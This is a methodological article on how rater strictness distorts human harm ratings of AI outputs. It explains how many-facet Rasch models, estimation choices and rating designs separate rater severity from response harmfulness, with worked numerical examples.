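# Separating rater severity from true harmfulness in human safety evaluations

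## What goes into a human harm rating

In a human safety evaluation, people read an AI model's output and judge whether it is harmful. Developers use the results to compare models and to help decide whether to release one. People differ in how readily they see harm, so a model's measured safety depends partly on who rated it. Exam boards have long had the same problem, since a candidate's mark depends partly on the examiner. Researchers in educational testing have developed statistical methods to deal with it. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how strict each rater is and corrects the scores accordingly. Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in a set of ratings and predicts how dependable another set would be. Researchers have begun to apply both methods to AI.

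### From prompts to a violation rate

Evaluators send a set of prompts to the model, which produces one response to each. Raters judge each response on a form. Each question on the form, such as "does this contain misinformation?", is a criterion. The evaluators then combine the answers into a single figure, usually a violation rate (the share of responses that raters flagged) or a mean score.

OpenAI ran an evaluation of this kind when it changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, took 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, all related to illicit behaviour. For each prompt, three to five reviewers compared responses from two unnamed models side by side and rated each response 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe). Yuan and colleagues counted a 2 or a 3 as safe. GPT-5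 Thinking scored 0.90 and the older o3 scored 0.85, or violation rates of 10% and 15%. With this cutoff, each time a reviewer chooses "borderline unsafe" where others choose "borderline safe", that rating counts as a full violation.

Raters decide different things in different evaluations. OpenAI's reviewers used their own judgment, without seeing the company's safety policy. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, annotators were given the relevant rule and decided whether the text broke it. In DICES, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 chatbot conversations on a much broader question. As *SimBench* (2025) reproduces it, raters consider every kind of harmful content, bias and misinformation, and answer yes, no or unsure to whether the last reply seems unsafe for any reason. The instructions in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025)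 were to score only the response, however harmful the request, and to put borderline cases in the middle of a ten-point scale. A stated rule still leaves some room for personal strictness, though presumably less than a question about whether a reply seems unsafe.

Researchers also choose how to count violations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour in conversation, reports both the share of all checks that a model violated and the share of conversations with at least one violation. A model that fails one check in ten in every conversation scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

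### The ingredients of a single rating

When a rater flags a response as harmful, the reason may lie partly in the model, which is what the evaluation is meant to measure, and partly in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. Chance also affects the rating, because a model usually answers the same prompt differently each time and the rater sees only one response. OpenAI's automated graders scored four responses per prompt from each model, while its human reviewers saw one. The rating also depends on the criterion, since some criteria call for a "yes" only when the content is very bad.

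A harm rating also depends on the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe severe raters as those who consistently give lower scores than others, whatever the quality of the response. They point out that two equally good models can get different ratings simply because one rater is harsher than another.

These ingredients also combine, in what statisticians call interactions. A rater may be strict about medical advice but relaxed about swearing, or a model may be safe in English but unsafe in Hindi. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, splits the variation among models, test questions and raters into seven parts: one for each of the three, one for each pairing, and one for all three together. Whatever remains is chance, such as a misread sentence. Nobody can tell from a single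 rating which of these affected it.

### Equal models, unequal scores

Take two models, A and B, whose responses are equally harmful, and two raters. The strict rater flags 30% of responses from either model and the lenient rater flags 10%. By an accident of scheduling, the strict rater sees 80% of A's responses and 20% of B's, and the lenient rater sees the rest. The violation rates are then:

- Model A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%
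- Model B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

A looks nearly twice as harmful as B, but the whole 12-point gap comes from the schedule. The gap is more than double the one OpenAI found between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, where each reviewer saw both models' responses, so a strict reviewer affected both models' scores. With 1,000 ratings per model, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so someone using a standard test would wrongly conclude with high confidence that A is worse. Collecting 100,000 ratings per model on the same schedule would only increase that confidence.

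If each rater had seen half of each model's responses, both models would have scored 20%. That would make the comparison between the models fair, but their scores would still depend on how strict the raters were. Two strict raters would have given both models 30%, and two lenient raters would have given both 10%. If the developer's limit for release were 15%, the choice of raters would determine whether the models met it.

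Percentages are an awkward unit for strictness because they stop at 0 and 100. Nobody can be 20 points stricter than a rater who already flags 90%. Rasch models instead use the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds of a flag are the probability of flagging divided by the probability of not flagging. If the strict rater flags a response with probability 30%, the logit is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. If the lenient rater flags the same response with probability 10%, the logit is ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so the two raters are 1.35 logits apart. If the lenient rater flags a more harmful response half the time (0 logits), the same gap puts the strict rater at 1.35 logits, which is a 79% probability of flagging it.

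### From examination marks to rater models

In 1888 the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth tried to estimate how much examination marks depend on chance. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) recount in *The History of Educational Measurement* that he divided the error in a mark into an effect of the task, an effect of the examiner and an interaction between them, which covers most of the list above. He defined the "true mark" as the average that a great many equally competent examiners would give. He noted that a mark, unlike a merchant's rough weighing, can't be checked on a finer instrument.

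Two years later Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities*, compared the marks that two examiners had given to the same 400 pieces of English composition. The two sets differed by a constant of about 20 marks, nearly a tenth of the average mark. When Edgeworth subtracted this difference, which he called a "personal equation", the typical gap between two marks for the same piece fell only from 67 to 64. Correcting for one examiner being stricter throughout therefore left most of the discrepancy in place. Some of what remained was probably due to examiners being inconsistent with themselves. When a Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School re-marked forty geometry papers after some weeks, her two sets of marks differed by 12%, compared with 15% to 28% in Edgeworth's comparisons between examiners.

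Edgeworth thought the constant difference perhaps should not count at all, because it affects every candidate equally and does not change their order. That is right when the same examiners mark everyone and only the order matters. It is wrong for models A and B, because their raters saw unequal shares of each, and wherever the outcome depends on a fixed limit.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch took a different route in work that Wright, in *The origin of the Rasch model*, dates to 1951–1959. He wanted to define a person's ability and a question's difficulty together, on one scale. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser started a handbook of measurement in 1957. They began with reliability because they believed others had already dealt with it thoroughly, and, according to Clauser and colleagues, they never got past that chapter. The attempt produced generalizability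 theory, which appeared in three articles from 1963–1965 and a 1972 book that Cronbach later admitted had "proved indigestible".

Linacre (1989) extended Rasch's model to include raters in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a University of Chicago dissertation. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) applied the extended model to an examination for laboratory technicians, with 287 candidates and 15 judges, in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*. Although the judges were thoroughly trained, their severity varied over a range of 0.86 logits. After the model adjusted for the judges each candidate had, a candidate with a raw score of 25 out of 45 received nearly the same estimate as one who had scored 33 (0.43 and 0.41 logits). *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes Linacre's model as one of the most widely used for work that raters score, though newer versions let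 a rater's severity change over time.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Evaluators often support their ratings by reporting agreement, which is how often raters gave the same answer to the same response. Agreement can be high by chance. If two raters each flag 5% of responses at random, without reading them, they will still agree about 90% of the time, because both mostly answer "safe". Statistics such as kappa correct for this. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In human ratings of machine-written summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found identical scores for factual accuracy in 68.5% of cases, but a weighted kappa of only 0.50. They attributed the low kappa to raters' tendency to give nearly everything a 7 out of 7.

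Ratings are reliable if repeating them would show the same differences between responses, or between models. Reliability is commonly defined as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four models to mental-health prompts on eight criteria. The reliability of a single rater was 0.27 overall, so about 27% of the variation came from differences between responses, and the rest came from rater disagreement and error. Reliability and agreement can differ. For example, if one rater always scores exactly one point above another, the two never agree on a score, but they put the responses in the same order.

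Validity is whether the scores measure harm. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A panel of only strict raters could be wrong in the same way. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found a less obvious failure when nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on the criterion about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.758, but the five answer options did not work as successive steps on a scale. High agreement therefore did not show that the scale was sound. Calling a rating correct or wrong also assumes that a response has a single true harmfulness, which is open to dispute.

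### Three meanings of "difficulty"

The term "item difficulty", from test theory, is ambiguous in safety work because both words have more than one meaning. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, an item is a benchmark question, which in a safety evaluation would be a prompt. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use "item" to mean a criterion. "Difficulty" can mean three separate things.

A prompt is difficult if models struggle to answer it safely. A criterion is difficult if raters endorse it only for very harmful responses. The hate speech survey that Sachdeva and Boudol used has ten criteria, ranging from disrespect and insult to violence and genocide, and a comment can easily be insulting without meeting the most severe criteria. A case is difficult to judge if competent raters hesitate or disagree about it. *BabelSafe* includes some responses written to be close to the line between allowed and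 forbidden. Individual annotators matched the benchmark's labels on 72.6% of these, compared with 81.6% across all the kinds of text they saw. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) focuses on this kind of difficulty and estimates the quality of each text separately.

The three do not always go together. For example, a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of nearly every model is very hard for models to handle safely, but the responses are among the easiest for raters to judge.

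### Which way severity points

Rater severity is how strict a rater is across all responses. The term comes from tests on which a high score is good, so a severe rater gives low scores, and the standard Rasch formula subtracts the rater's severity from the quality of the work. This causes no confusion when raters score summaries, because the severe rater is the one who finds more fault.

The meaning of "severe" reverses on a harm scale. If a high score means more harm and the formula is unchanged, a severe rater gives low harm scores and so flags less. Sachdeva and Boudol define severity this way, and their more severe raters are less likely to call a comment hateful. According to Linacre's *Negatively-oriented facet*, a manual page for the Facets program that fits these models, a higher rater value conventionally means a stricter rater in educational measurement and a more lenient one in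 health care.

It is easy to confuse the direction of a harm scale. Jafari and colleagues describe all their scales as running from 1, the worst, to 5, the best, but later read high scores on the two harm criteria as more harm. One psychiatrist gave the highest scores on both, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. That rater was the strictest of the three about harm on the later reading, but the most lenient on the original description. The word "severity" can also cause confusion, because *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses it for how harmful the content is, with no reference to the rater.

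Below, "severity" describes only raters, and a higher value means a rater flags more. Values from harm studies that used the opposite convention are shown with the sign reversed.

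## How the many-facet Rasch model separates severity from harm

The many-facet Rasch model predicts each rating from a few numbers, including one for how harmful the response is and one for how strict the rater is. Evaluators estimate all of them from the ratings, so nobody has to decide beforehand which raters are strict. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that training does not easily change how judges see things, and that correcting scores for severity is more manageable and fairer than training raters to agree. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes in a Council of Europe manual, reports that after extensive training, 18 raters of a German writing exam still differed in severity by up to 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the spread among the examinees. Eckes still considers training useful for making each rater self-consistent,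 which matters because the model cannot correct for strictness that varies at random.

### A single yes/no question

Rasch's original model has two terms: the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. With raters added, and with harm in the place of ability, the equation for a yes/no criterion is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = harm + severity − criterion difficulty

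P is the probability that a given rater answers "yes" to a given criterion for a given response. P rises with the harmfulness of the response and the severity of the rater, and falls as the criterion becomes more demanding. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by e, about 2.72.

Suppose the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the average rater, whose severity is 0, flags a response 20% of the time. The odds of a flag are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the harm score is ln(0.25) = −1.39. A rater one logit stricter would have odds of 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and flag the same response about 40% of the time, while a rater one logit more lenient would have odds of 0.25 / 2.72 = 0.092 and flag it about 8% of the time.

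Evaluators see the flags and have to infer the harm from them. If four strict raters (severity +1) judge response X, four lenient raters (severity −1) judge response Y, and two raters in each group flag the response, the raw flag rate is 50% for both. But a strict rater flags half the time only when the harm score is −1, and a lenient rater only when it is +1. The average rater would therefore flag X about 27% of the time and Y about 73%.

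When the raters of a response differ in severity, the calculation takes some trial and error. Suppose raters at +1, 0 and −1 judge a response and one of them flags it. At a harm score of −0.8, their probabilities of flagging are 55%, 31% and 14%, which add up to one expected flag. So −0.8 is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed flags most probable. In Rasch models this is always the value at which the expected score equals the observed score, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* explains. (Winsteps publishes Facets, the program most often used for these models.)

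### Why the number of flags is enough

The estimate of −0.8 is the same whichever of the three raters raised the flag. If only the lenient rater flagged the response, the strict rater passed it, and that pass offsets the stronger evidence of harm that the lenient rater's flag seems to provide.

The algebra shows that the two cancel exactly. The probability that only rater j flags the response is e^(harm + severity of j) divided by a quantity that is the same for all three raters. So if exactly one of them flags it, the probability that it was rater j is:

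e^(severity of j) / (sum of e^severity over the three raters)

When exactly one of the three raters flags a response, it is the strict rater 67% of the time, the average rater 24% and the lenient rater 9%, however harmful the response is. Once the number of flags is known, who raised them therefore adds no information about harm. This makes the number of flags a sufficient statistic for harm, but only for a given set of raters. X and Y both received two flags, but their harm scores are two logits apart because different raters judged them.

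The same cancellation lets us compare raters without knowing how harmful the responses were. When raters A and B judge the same response and only one flags it, the odds that it was A are e^(severity of A − severity of B). If A alone flagged 60 of their shared responses and B alone flagged 22, the estimated difference in severity is ln(60/22) ≈ 1.0 logit. With a more harmful batch, both raters would have flagged the same response more often, but the expected ratio of A-only to B-only flags would have been the same.

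This works because the terms only add. If A's severity depended on the response, A's difference from B would depend on which responses they shared. Additivity also lets evaluators compare raters who have no responses in common. If A is one logit stricter than B, and B is half a logit stricter than C, then A is 1.5 logits stricter than C, provided A and C each share enough responses with B. Linacre and colleagues call this property objectivity and describe the resulting measures as "judge-freed". The property holds only as far as the ratings fit the model.

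### Scales with more than two categories

Many rating forms offer several ordered answers. The model treats the step from each category to the next as a yes/no decision of its own:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = harm + severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k

P_k is the probability of category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below it. When the first three terms add up to threshold_k, the two categories are equally likely.

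Take a scale of 0 (harmless), 1 (borderline) and 2 (harmful), with thresholds at −1 and +1, and write x for harm + severity − difficulty. The odds of a 1 against a 0 are e^(x + 1), and the odds of a 2 against a 1 are e^(x − 1). Multiplying them gives the odds of a 2 against a 0, which are e^(2x). The three probabilities then follow, because they have to add up to 1. For a response with a harm score of 0 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0:

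| Rater severity | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |
| +1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |

Linacre's usual form of the model is ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k. When a high rating means more harm, its terms correspond as follows:

| Usual form | Name in educational testing | On the harm scale |
|---|---|---|
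| B | Ability of the examinee | Harm score |
| D | Difficulty of the item | Criterion difficulty |
| C | Severity of the judge | Rater severity with the sign reversed |
| F_k | Height of step k | Threshold |

If the form rates safety instead, C keeps its sign and B, which is then the response's safety, has to change.

The equation above uses one set of thresholds for every criterion, which makes it a rating-scale model. A partial-credit model gives each criterion its own thresholds. Niu, Bradley and colleagues describe both versions in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* and recommend partial credit when a fixed distance between thresholds would not suit every criterion. In safety work, for example, the step from "somewhat" to "very" may be small for rudeness and large for incitement to violence.

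Estimating separate thresholds for each criterion takes more data. With ten criteria of five categories each, a rating-scale model has four thresholds and a partial-credit model has forty. Winsteps' *Estimation considerations* advises at least ten ratings in every category for stable estimates. Raters of a fairly safe model may rarely use the top categories, and many safety datasets will therefore have too few ratings for separate thresholds. Some versions of the many-facet Rasch model also give each rater separate thresholds.

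### Estimating harm and severity together

The examples so far took the severities as known. In a real evaluation they are unknown too, and Facets estimates everything at once by joint maximum likelihood:

1. Give every response, rater, criterion and threshold a reasonable starting value.
2. Update each value as though all the others were correct.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing by more than a small limit.

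When estimation ends, the expected total for every response, rater and criterion equals the observed total. Winsteps recommends this method because it handles irregular designs and missing ratings, which are both common in annotation projects.

Joint maximum likelihood exaggerates differences when each response has few ratings. Collecting more responses does not fix this, because every new response adds another unknown harm score. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, identifies this as the Neyman–Scott inconsistency. If A and B are the only two raters, the method places every response with one flag exactly midway between them on the scale. Each rater is then only half the gap away from the response, so the method has to double the gap to reproduce the 60-to-22 split. It reports 2.0 logits, where the direct comparison gave 1.0.

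*A Comparison of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply the estimates by (I − 1)/I, where I is the number of items. With two raters and one criterion, the raters take the place of the items, so the correction halves the estimates. With five raters, it multiplies them by 0.8. Facets applies no correction, and Winsteps defends this by arguing that the bias is almost always smaller than the standard error. That is reasonable for an exam with fifteen marks per candidate. But a safety evaluation with two or three raters and one yes/no question is close to the worst case, and exaggerated severities would overcorrect the harm scores. Evaluators can measure the bias by simulating datasets from their own estimates (Winsteps suggests at least ten, and preferably a hundred), refitting the model and checking how much the estimates have spread out.

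Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the inconsistency by not estimating each response's harm at the same time as the severities. It assumes that harm scores follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over all the values a response might have. According to *Accuracy of Rasch model item parameter estimation*, this produces estimates for the items and the population but not for individual cases, so harm scores for particular responses need a further step.

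Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!* objects that the distribution assumed in marginal estimation may not match the real one. This is a serious worry for safety data, where a model may give thousands of harmless responses and a handful of terrible ones, which is far from a normal distribution. Winsteps also says the method has to reduce several facets to two. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) at least partly overcomes the second problem by developing marginal estimation for generalized many-facet models, with an approximation that makes it practical for large numbers of students and raters.

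Bayesian fitting puts a prior distribution on every unknown, including the severities. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, give nearly all of them normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A sampling algorithm then draws many plausible sets of values, and their average is the estimate. Bürkner, in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, shows how to fit a wide range of item response models this way with general-purpose software.

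A prior pulls uncertain estimates towards its centre. The response that one of three raters flagged had a maximum-likelihood harm score of −0.8. With Uto and Ueno's prior on harm, the score would be about −0.3, because three ratings are too little evidence to move the estimate far from the prior's average of 0. If raters flag only a few per cent of responses, 0 is a poor assumption for the average, and evaluators should estimate it from the data.

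### Where zero is

Adding one logit to every harm score and subtracting one from every severity leaves all the predictions unchanged. The ratings therefore cannot determine where zero is, so the analyst has to choose. When analyzing the German writing exam, Eckes set the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, made the thresholds add up to zero and left the examinees' scores unconstrained.

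If a panel consisted only of two strict raters who each flag 30% of responses, the Rasch model would put both at zero severity, and the adjusted figure would still be 30%. The model corrects for differences within a panel, but it cannot detect that the whole panel is too strict. According to Winsteps' *Fair average*, Facets assumes that the average rater applies the required standard.

Evaluators can measure rater severity against an outside standard. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, Eckes (2020) had nine raters and one expert mark 200 examinees' answers to 15 listening questions as right or wrong. The study set the expert's severity to zero, so the other raters' severities were measured relative to the expert rather than to their own average. A safety team could do the same with a policy specialist, or with responses whose harm it has already agreed on. The adjusted scores would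 then be relative to that standard, so any error in the standard would carry over to them.

### How precise a harm score is

For a yes/no criterion, the standard error of a harm score is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of P × (1 − P) over all the ratings. P × (1 − P) is never more than 0.25, so five ratings on one yes/no criterion give a standard error of at least 0.89 logits, nearly as large as the gap between the average rater and the strict one in the first example. Reducing it to 0.5 takes at least 16 ratings. If raters flag a response only 5% of the time, it takes 85, because a rating that is almost certain to be "no" adds little information.

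Scales with more categories provide more information per rating, but individual scores remain imprecise. In the German writing exam, the examinees in the chapter's examples each had six ratings on a four-category scale, and their standard errors were about 0.8 logits. Severity estimates are more precise because each rater judges many responses. The rater with 204 ratings had a standard error of 0.15, and one with 60 ratings had a standard error of 0.30.

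Correcting for severity does not remove this uncertainty. Two laboratory technicians in Linacre and colleagues' data had the same raw score, 25 out of 45. After adjustment, their estimates were 0.43 and −0.19 logits, a difference of 0.62. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.27, so a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten between technicians of equal ability.

Responses that no rater flags are a harder problem, and they are usually the majority in safety data. The expected score can equal an observed score of zero only if the harm score is minus infinity. Facets therefore estimates harm after adding 0.3 points to a score of zero or subtracting 0.3 from a perfect score, as Winsteps' *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)* explains. Facets leaves these responses out when it estimates everything else. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* gives a rationale for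 a larger correction of half a point, which is that observed scores are whole numbers, so a response with an expected score under 0.5 would normally receive a zero. The paper also lists a third and a quarter of a point as common corrections.

The size of the correction affects the results. If five average raters all pass a response, a correction of 0.3 gives it a harm score of −2.75, and a correction of 0.5 gives −2.20. A score of −2.75 means that an average rater would flag the response 6% of the time. In an evaluation where 90% of the responses have no flags, those responses alone would add 5.4 percentage points to the average violation rate, so averaging such scores is a bad way to decide whether a model is under a limit of a few per cent. Marginal and Bayesian methods don't need an arbitrary correction, because they use the distribution of harm across all the responses to estimate how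 harmful an unflagged one is likely to be, but they depend on that distribution being right.

### From logits back to ratings

Few people who decide on a release think in logits, so the analyst can convert a harm score into an ordinary rating. To do this, the analyst puts the average severity and the average criterion difficulty into the equation, works out the probability of each category and calculates the expected rating. Winsteps calls the result a fair average. For a yes/no criterion, it is the probability that a rater of average severity would flag the response.

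For the equally harmful models A and B, the average rater is halfway between the strict rater (−0.85 logits) and the lenient one (−2.20), at −1.52 logits, or an 18% chance of flagging. Both models therefore have an adjusted rate of 18%, which removes the false difference between their raw rates of 26% and 14%.

If each rater had judged half of each model's responses, however, the rate would have been 20%. The two figures differ because the conversion from logits to percentages is nonlinear, so an average rater's rating differs slightly from the average of all the raters' ratings. Anyone who sets a release limit has to say which figure it applies to.

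In the German writing exam, adjusting the scores would have changed the final level of 53 examinees (17.3%), moving 41 down and 12 up, even though the raw and adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.96. One examinee had the two strictest raters and a raw average of 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The adjusted average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

Not all of these changes are well supported. Another examinee with a raw average of 4.33 also moved to level 5, with an adjusted average of 4.59. That examinee's estimate of 4.12 logits was only 0.36 above the boundary, less than half its standard error of 0.83. The adjusted score is a better guess than the raw one, but the examinee could easily belong on either side of the boundary.

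Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that adjusting for rater severity changed the ranking of the AI systems in their data on machine-written summaries. T5 had the highest raw average of the models, but after adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that the raw scores misrepresented how the systems compared. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they fitted the Rasch model separately to each system's summaries, and each fit has its own zero point. They could not estimate a version that covered all the systems together. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from differences between the zero points rather than from the correction for severity.

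### Should the data fit the model, or the model the data?

The Rasch model assumes that raters differ in severity but are equally good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. This is often untrue. Some raters read carefully, and others click through. General item response theory, the wider family of models to which Rasch's belongs, deals with this by adding parameters. Uto and Ueno's generalized model is one of the fullest versions. On the harm scale, with their tasks as criteria, it is:

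ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = rater consistency × criterion discrimination × (harm + severity − criterion difficulty − the rater's own threshold_k)

The more consistent a rater is, the more steeply their probability of flagging rises with harm. A criterion's discrimination affects the steepness in the same way. If the consistency and discrimination multipliers are both 1 and all raters share the same thresholds, the model reduces to the ordinary many-facet model.

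Uto and Ueno tested the extra parameters on simulated exams with 30 examinees, five tasks and ten raters. They generated ratings from the ordinary model and then replaced half of some raters' ratings with random ones. When six of the ten raters were unreliable in this way, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.18 standard deviations with the generalized model and 0.26 with a Rasch model that had separate thresholds for each rater but no consistency parameter. With two unreliable raters, the errors were 0.13 and 0.15. The generalized model was more accurate, but the simulation introduced exactly the fault that its consistency parameter describes. The order of the examinees stayed nearly the same under both models. Even with six unreliable raters, the correlations with true ability were 0.98 and 0.96.

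They also asked three students to grade real essays after reading each for no more than 15 seconds. They expected the students to be inconsistent, but the students' estimated consistency was not low. Raters can evidently be consistent even when they rush, so evaluators should not use the consistency parameter to judge whether raters were careful.

The first argument for the Rasch model is that it loses two useful properties when each rater also gets a consistency parameter. Suppose rater C has a consistency of 2 and a severity of 0, and rater D has a consistency of 0.5 and a severity of 0.5. C flags a very harmful response (+2 logits) 98% of the time and D 78%, so C looks stricter. For a fairly harmless response (−2 logits), C flags 2% of the time and D 32%, so D looks stricter. Raters can therefore no longer be ranked by severity independently of the responses they see, which was the appeal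 of the ordinary model. The number of flags a response receives is also no longer a sufficient statistic for its harmfulness, because one flag from C counts as much as four from D.

Supporters of Rasch conclude that the model should stay fixed. According to Winsteps, statisticians tend to take the data as the truth and look for a model that explains them, whereas Rasch methodology takes the underlying variable as the truth and treats ratings that don't fit as distortions of it. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, not as a reason to adjust the model. A Rasch analyst who finds a rater flagging at random would investigate that rater and perhaps remove the ratings, while someone using the generalized model would keep them and give them less weight.

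With the added flexibility, each rater needs five free parameters instead of one on a five-point scale. Uto and Ueno note that accuracy improves only if the better fit outweighs the extra estimation error. In their tests, the typical error in estimating a rater's consistency ranged from about 0.4 in some of the smallest datasets to about 0.12 in some of the largest, where an ordinary consistency value is 1.

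For safety ratings, it is better to report harm scores from the Rasch model and use the generalized model to check them. A developer can explain to an outsider that it corrected for strict raters, but it is much harder to justify counting one person's flag four times as much as another's, especially since the generalized model estimates a rater's consistency largely from how well their flags track everyone else's. A rater who recognises a kind of harm that the rest of the panel misses can therefore look just like a careless one, and the model would give both less weight. But if the two models give noticeably different harm scores, some raters are probably not using the scale as the Rasch model assumes, and evaluators should find out why before they rely on either set of scores.

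## Which rating designs make the separation possible

The Rasch model can separate severity from harm only if the ratings connect the raters to one another, usually because some of them judged the same responses. More ratings do not help if the plan leaves the raters unconnected, so evaluators should decide who rates which responses before rating starts.

### Two teams with no responses in common

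Suppose two teams use the same form, but no response goes to both. Take any number c, add it to the severity of everyone in team 1 and subtract it from the harm score of every response that team 1 rated. For each of team 1's ratings, the prediction depends on:

(harm − c) + (severity + c) − criterion difficulty = harm + severity − criterion difficulty

The two c's cancel, and team 2's predictions never contained c, so every value of c fits the data equally well.

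For example, suppose that team 1 flags 30% of its responses and team 2 flags 10%, and that each team's responses are all alike. Team 1's responses may be 1.35 logits more harmful and the teams equally strict, or team 1 may be 1.35 logits stricter and the responses equally harmful. Using the same criteria for both teams does not distinguish these explanations, because changing c does not change the criterion difficulties.

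Every Rasch analysis has an arbitrary zero, which causes no problem when all the scores share it, but two unconnected teams each have their own zero. In an example from *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997), students 1 and 2 belong to the same connected group, so the 2.34-logit difference between them is a real estimate. Student 11 belongs to another group, so the 0.54-logit difference between the scores the program prints for students 1 and 11 is meaningless.

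The usual diagnostics do not reveal disconnected groups. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, disconnection does not affect standard errors or fit statistics, and Facets prints one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Facets checks for disconnected groups by default, but the warning can come too late. The Japan Association for Language Teaching (JALT) published a question from the organiser of a speech contest in which 51 students spoke in three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges. Facets warned that the data might contain three disconnected groups only after the three highest scorers had received prizes. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the winners spoke best or had the most lenient panel.

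Unconnected teams distort a comparison between models A and B less if each team rates responses from both. Evaluators can then estimate the difference between the models on each team's own scale and average the two estimates. But if team 1 rates only A and team 2 rates only B, evaluators can't separate the difference between the models from the difference between the teams. This can easily happen when a developer compares a new model's violation rate with the rate that another vendor's raters gave the old model.

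### What random assignment can replace

If evaluators assign responses to the two teams at random, both teams should receive about equally harmful responses on average. The analyst can then set the two average harm scores equal (known as group anchoring in Facets) and attribute the remaining difference in flags to severity.

This method is more precise when there are more responses and their harm scores vary less. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits and each team receives 100 responses, chance will typically make the two teams' averages differ by about 0.28 logits. With 1,000 responses each, the difference falls to about 0.09 logits.

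Assigning raters to teams at random is a weaker substitute because there are far fewer raters than responses. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.7 logits and each team has five raters, two teams' average severities will typically differ by about 0.44 logits, however many responses they rate.

Random assignment also cannot show whether raters would flag the same responses. A careful rater who flags the worst 20% of responses has the same flag rate as a careless one who flags 20% at random. Evaluators can tell them apart only if other people rate some of the same responses.

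Random assignment doesn't help when the groups of responses differ by design. If team 1 rated only model A and team 2 only model B, setting the teams' averages equal would erase the difference between the models that the evaluation was meant to find. The same problem arises if one team rates Hindi responses and the other rates English ones, because these are not random halves of one pool. Bilingual raters who judge both could make the two teams' ratings comparable, provided they are equally strict in both languages.

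Marginal and Bayesian estimation usually assume that all harm scores come from one distribution, which implicitly assumes random assignment even if the analyst didn't intend it. These methods therefore produce a severity estimate for every rater even when the teams are unconnected, but the comparison between teams then depends entirely on that assumption.

### Overlap has to include responses that divide the raters

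You can check whether a plan is connected by drawing a point for each rater and each response, and a line between the rater and the response for each rating. The plan is connected, meaning it has no separate groups, if you can get from any point to any other along the lines.

However, a path of shared responses between two raters is not enough, because only responses that one rater flags and another passes help to compare their severity. A shared response that everybody passes adds nothing to the estimate, even though it links the raters in the design. The estimated difference in severity between two raters is finite only if each sometimes flags a response that the other passes, either directly or through a chain of such disagreements with other raters.

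Most responses in safety evaluations are harmless, which makes it harder to estimate the difference in severity between raters. Suppose two equally strict raters share 100 responses. If each rater would flag each response half the time, they will disagree on about 50, and the standard error of the estimated severity difference will be 0.28 logits. If each would flag each response only 2% of the time, they will disagree on about four, and the standard error will be about 1 logit. The shared responses should therefore include many borderline ones.

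### What each design costs

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every response. With 1,000 responses, ten raters and one criterion, this requires 10,000 ratings, but evaluators can compare all the raters directly and see how much they disagree about each response.

A nested design might have five fixed pairs of raters, with 200 responses for each pair. It needs only 2,000 ratings, but it allows comparisons between raters only within each pair.

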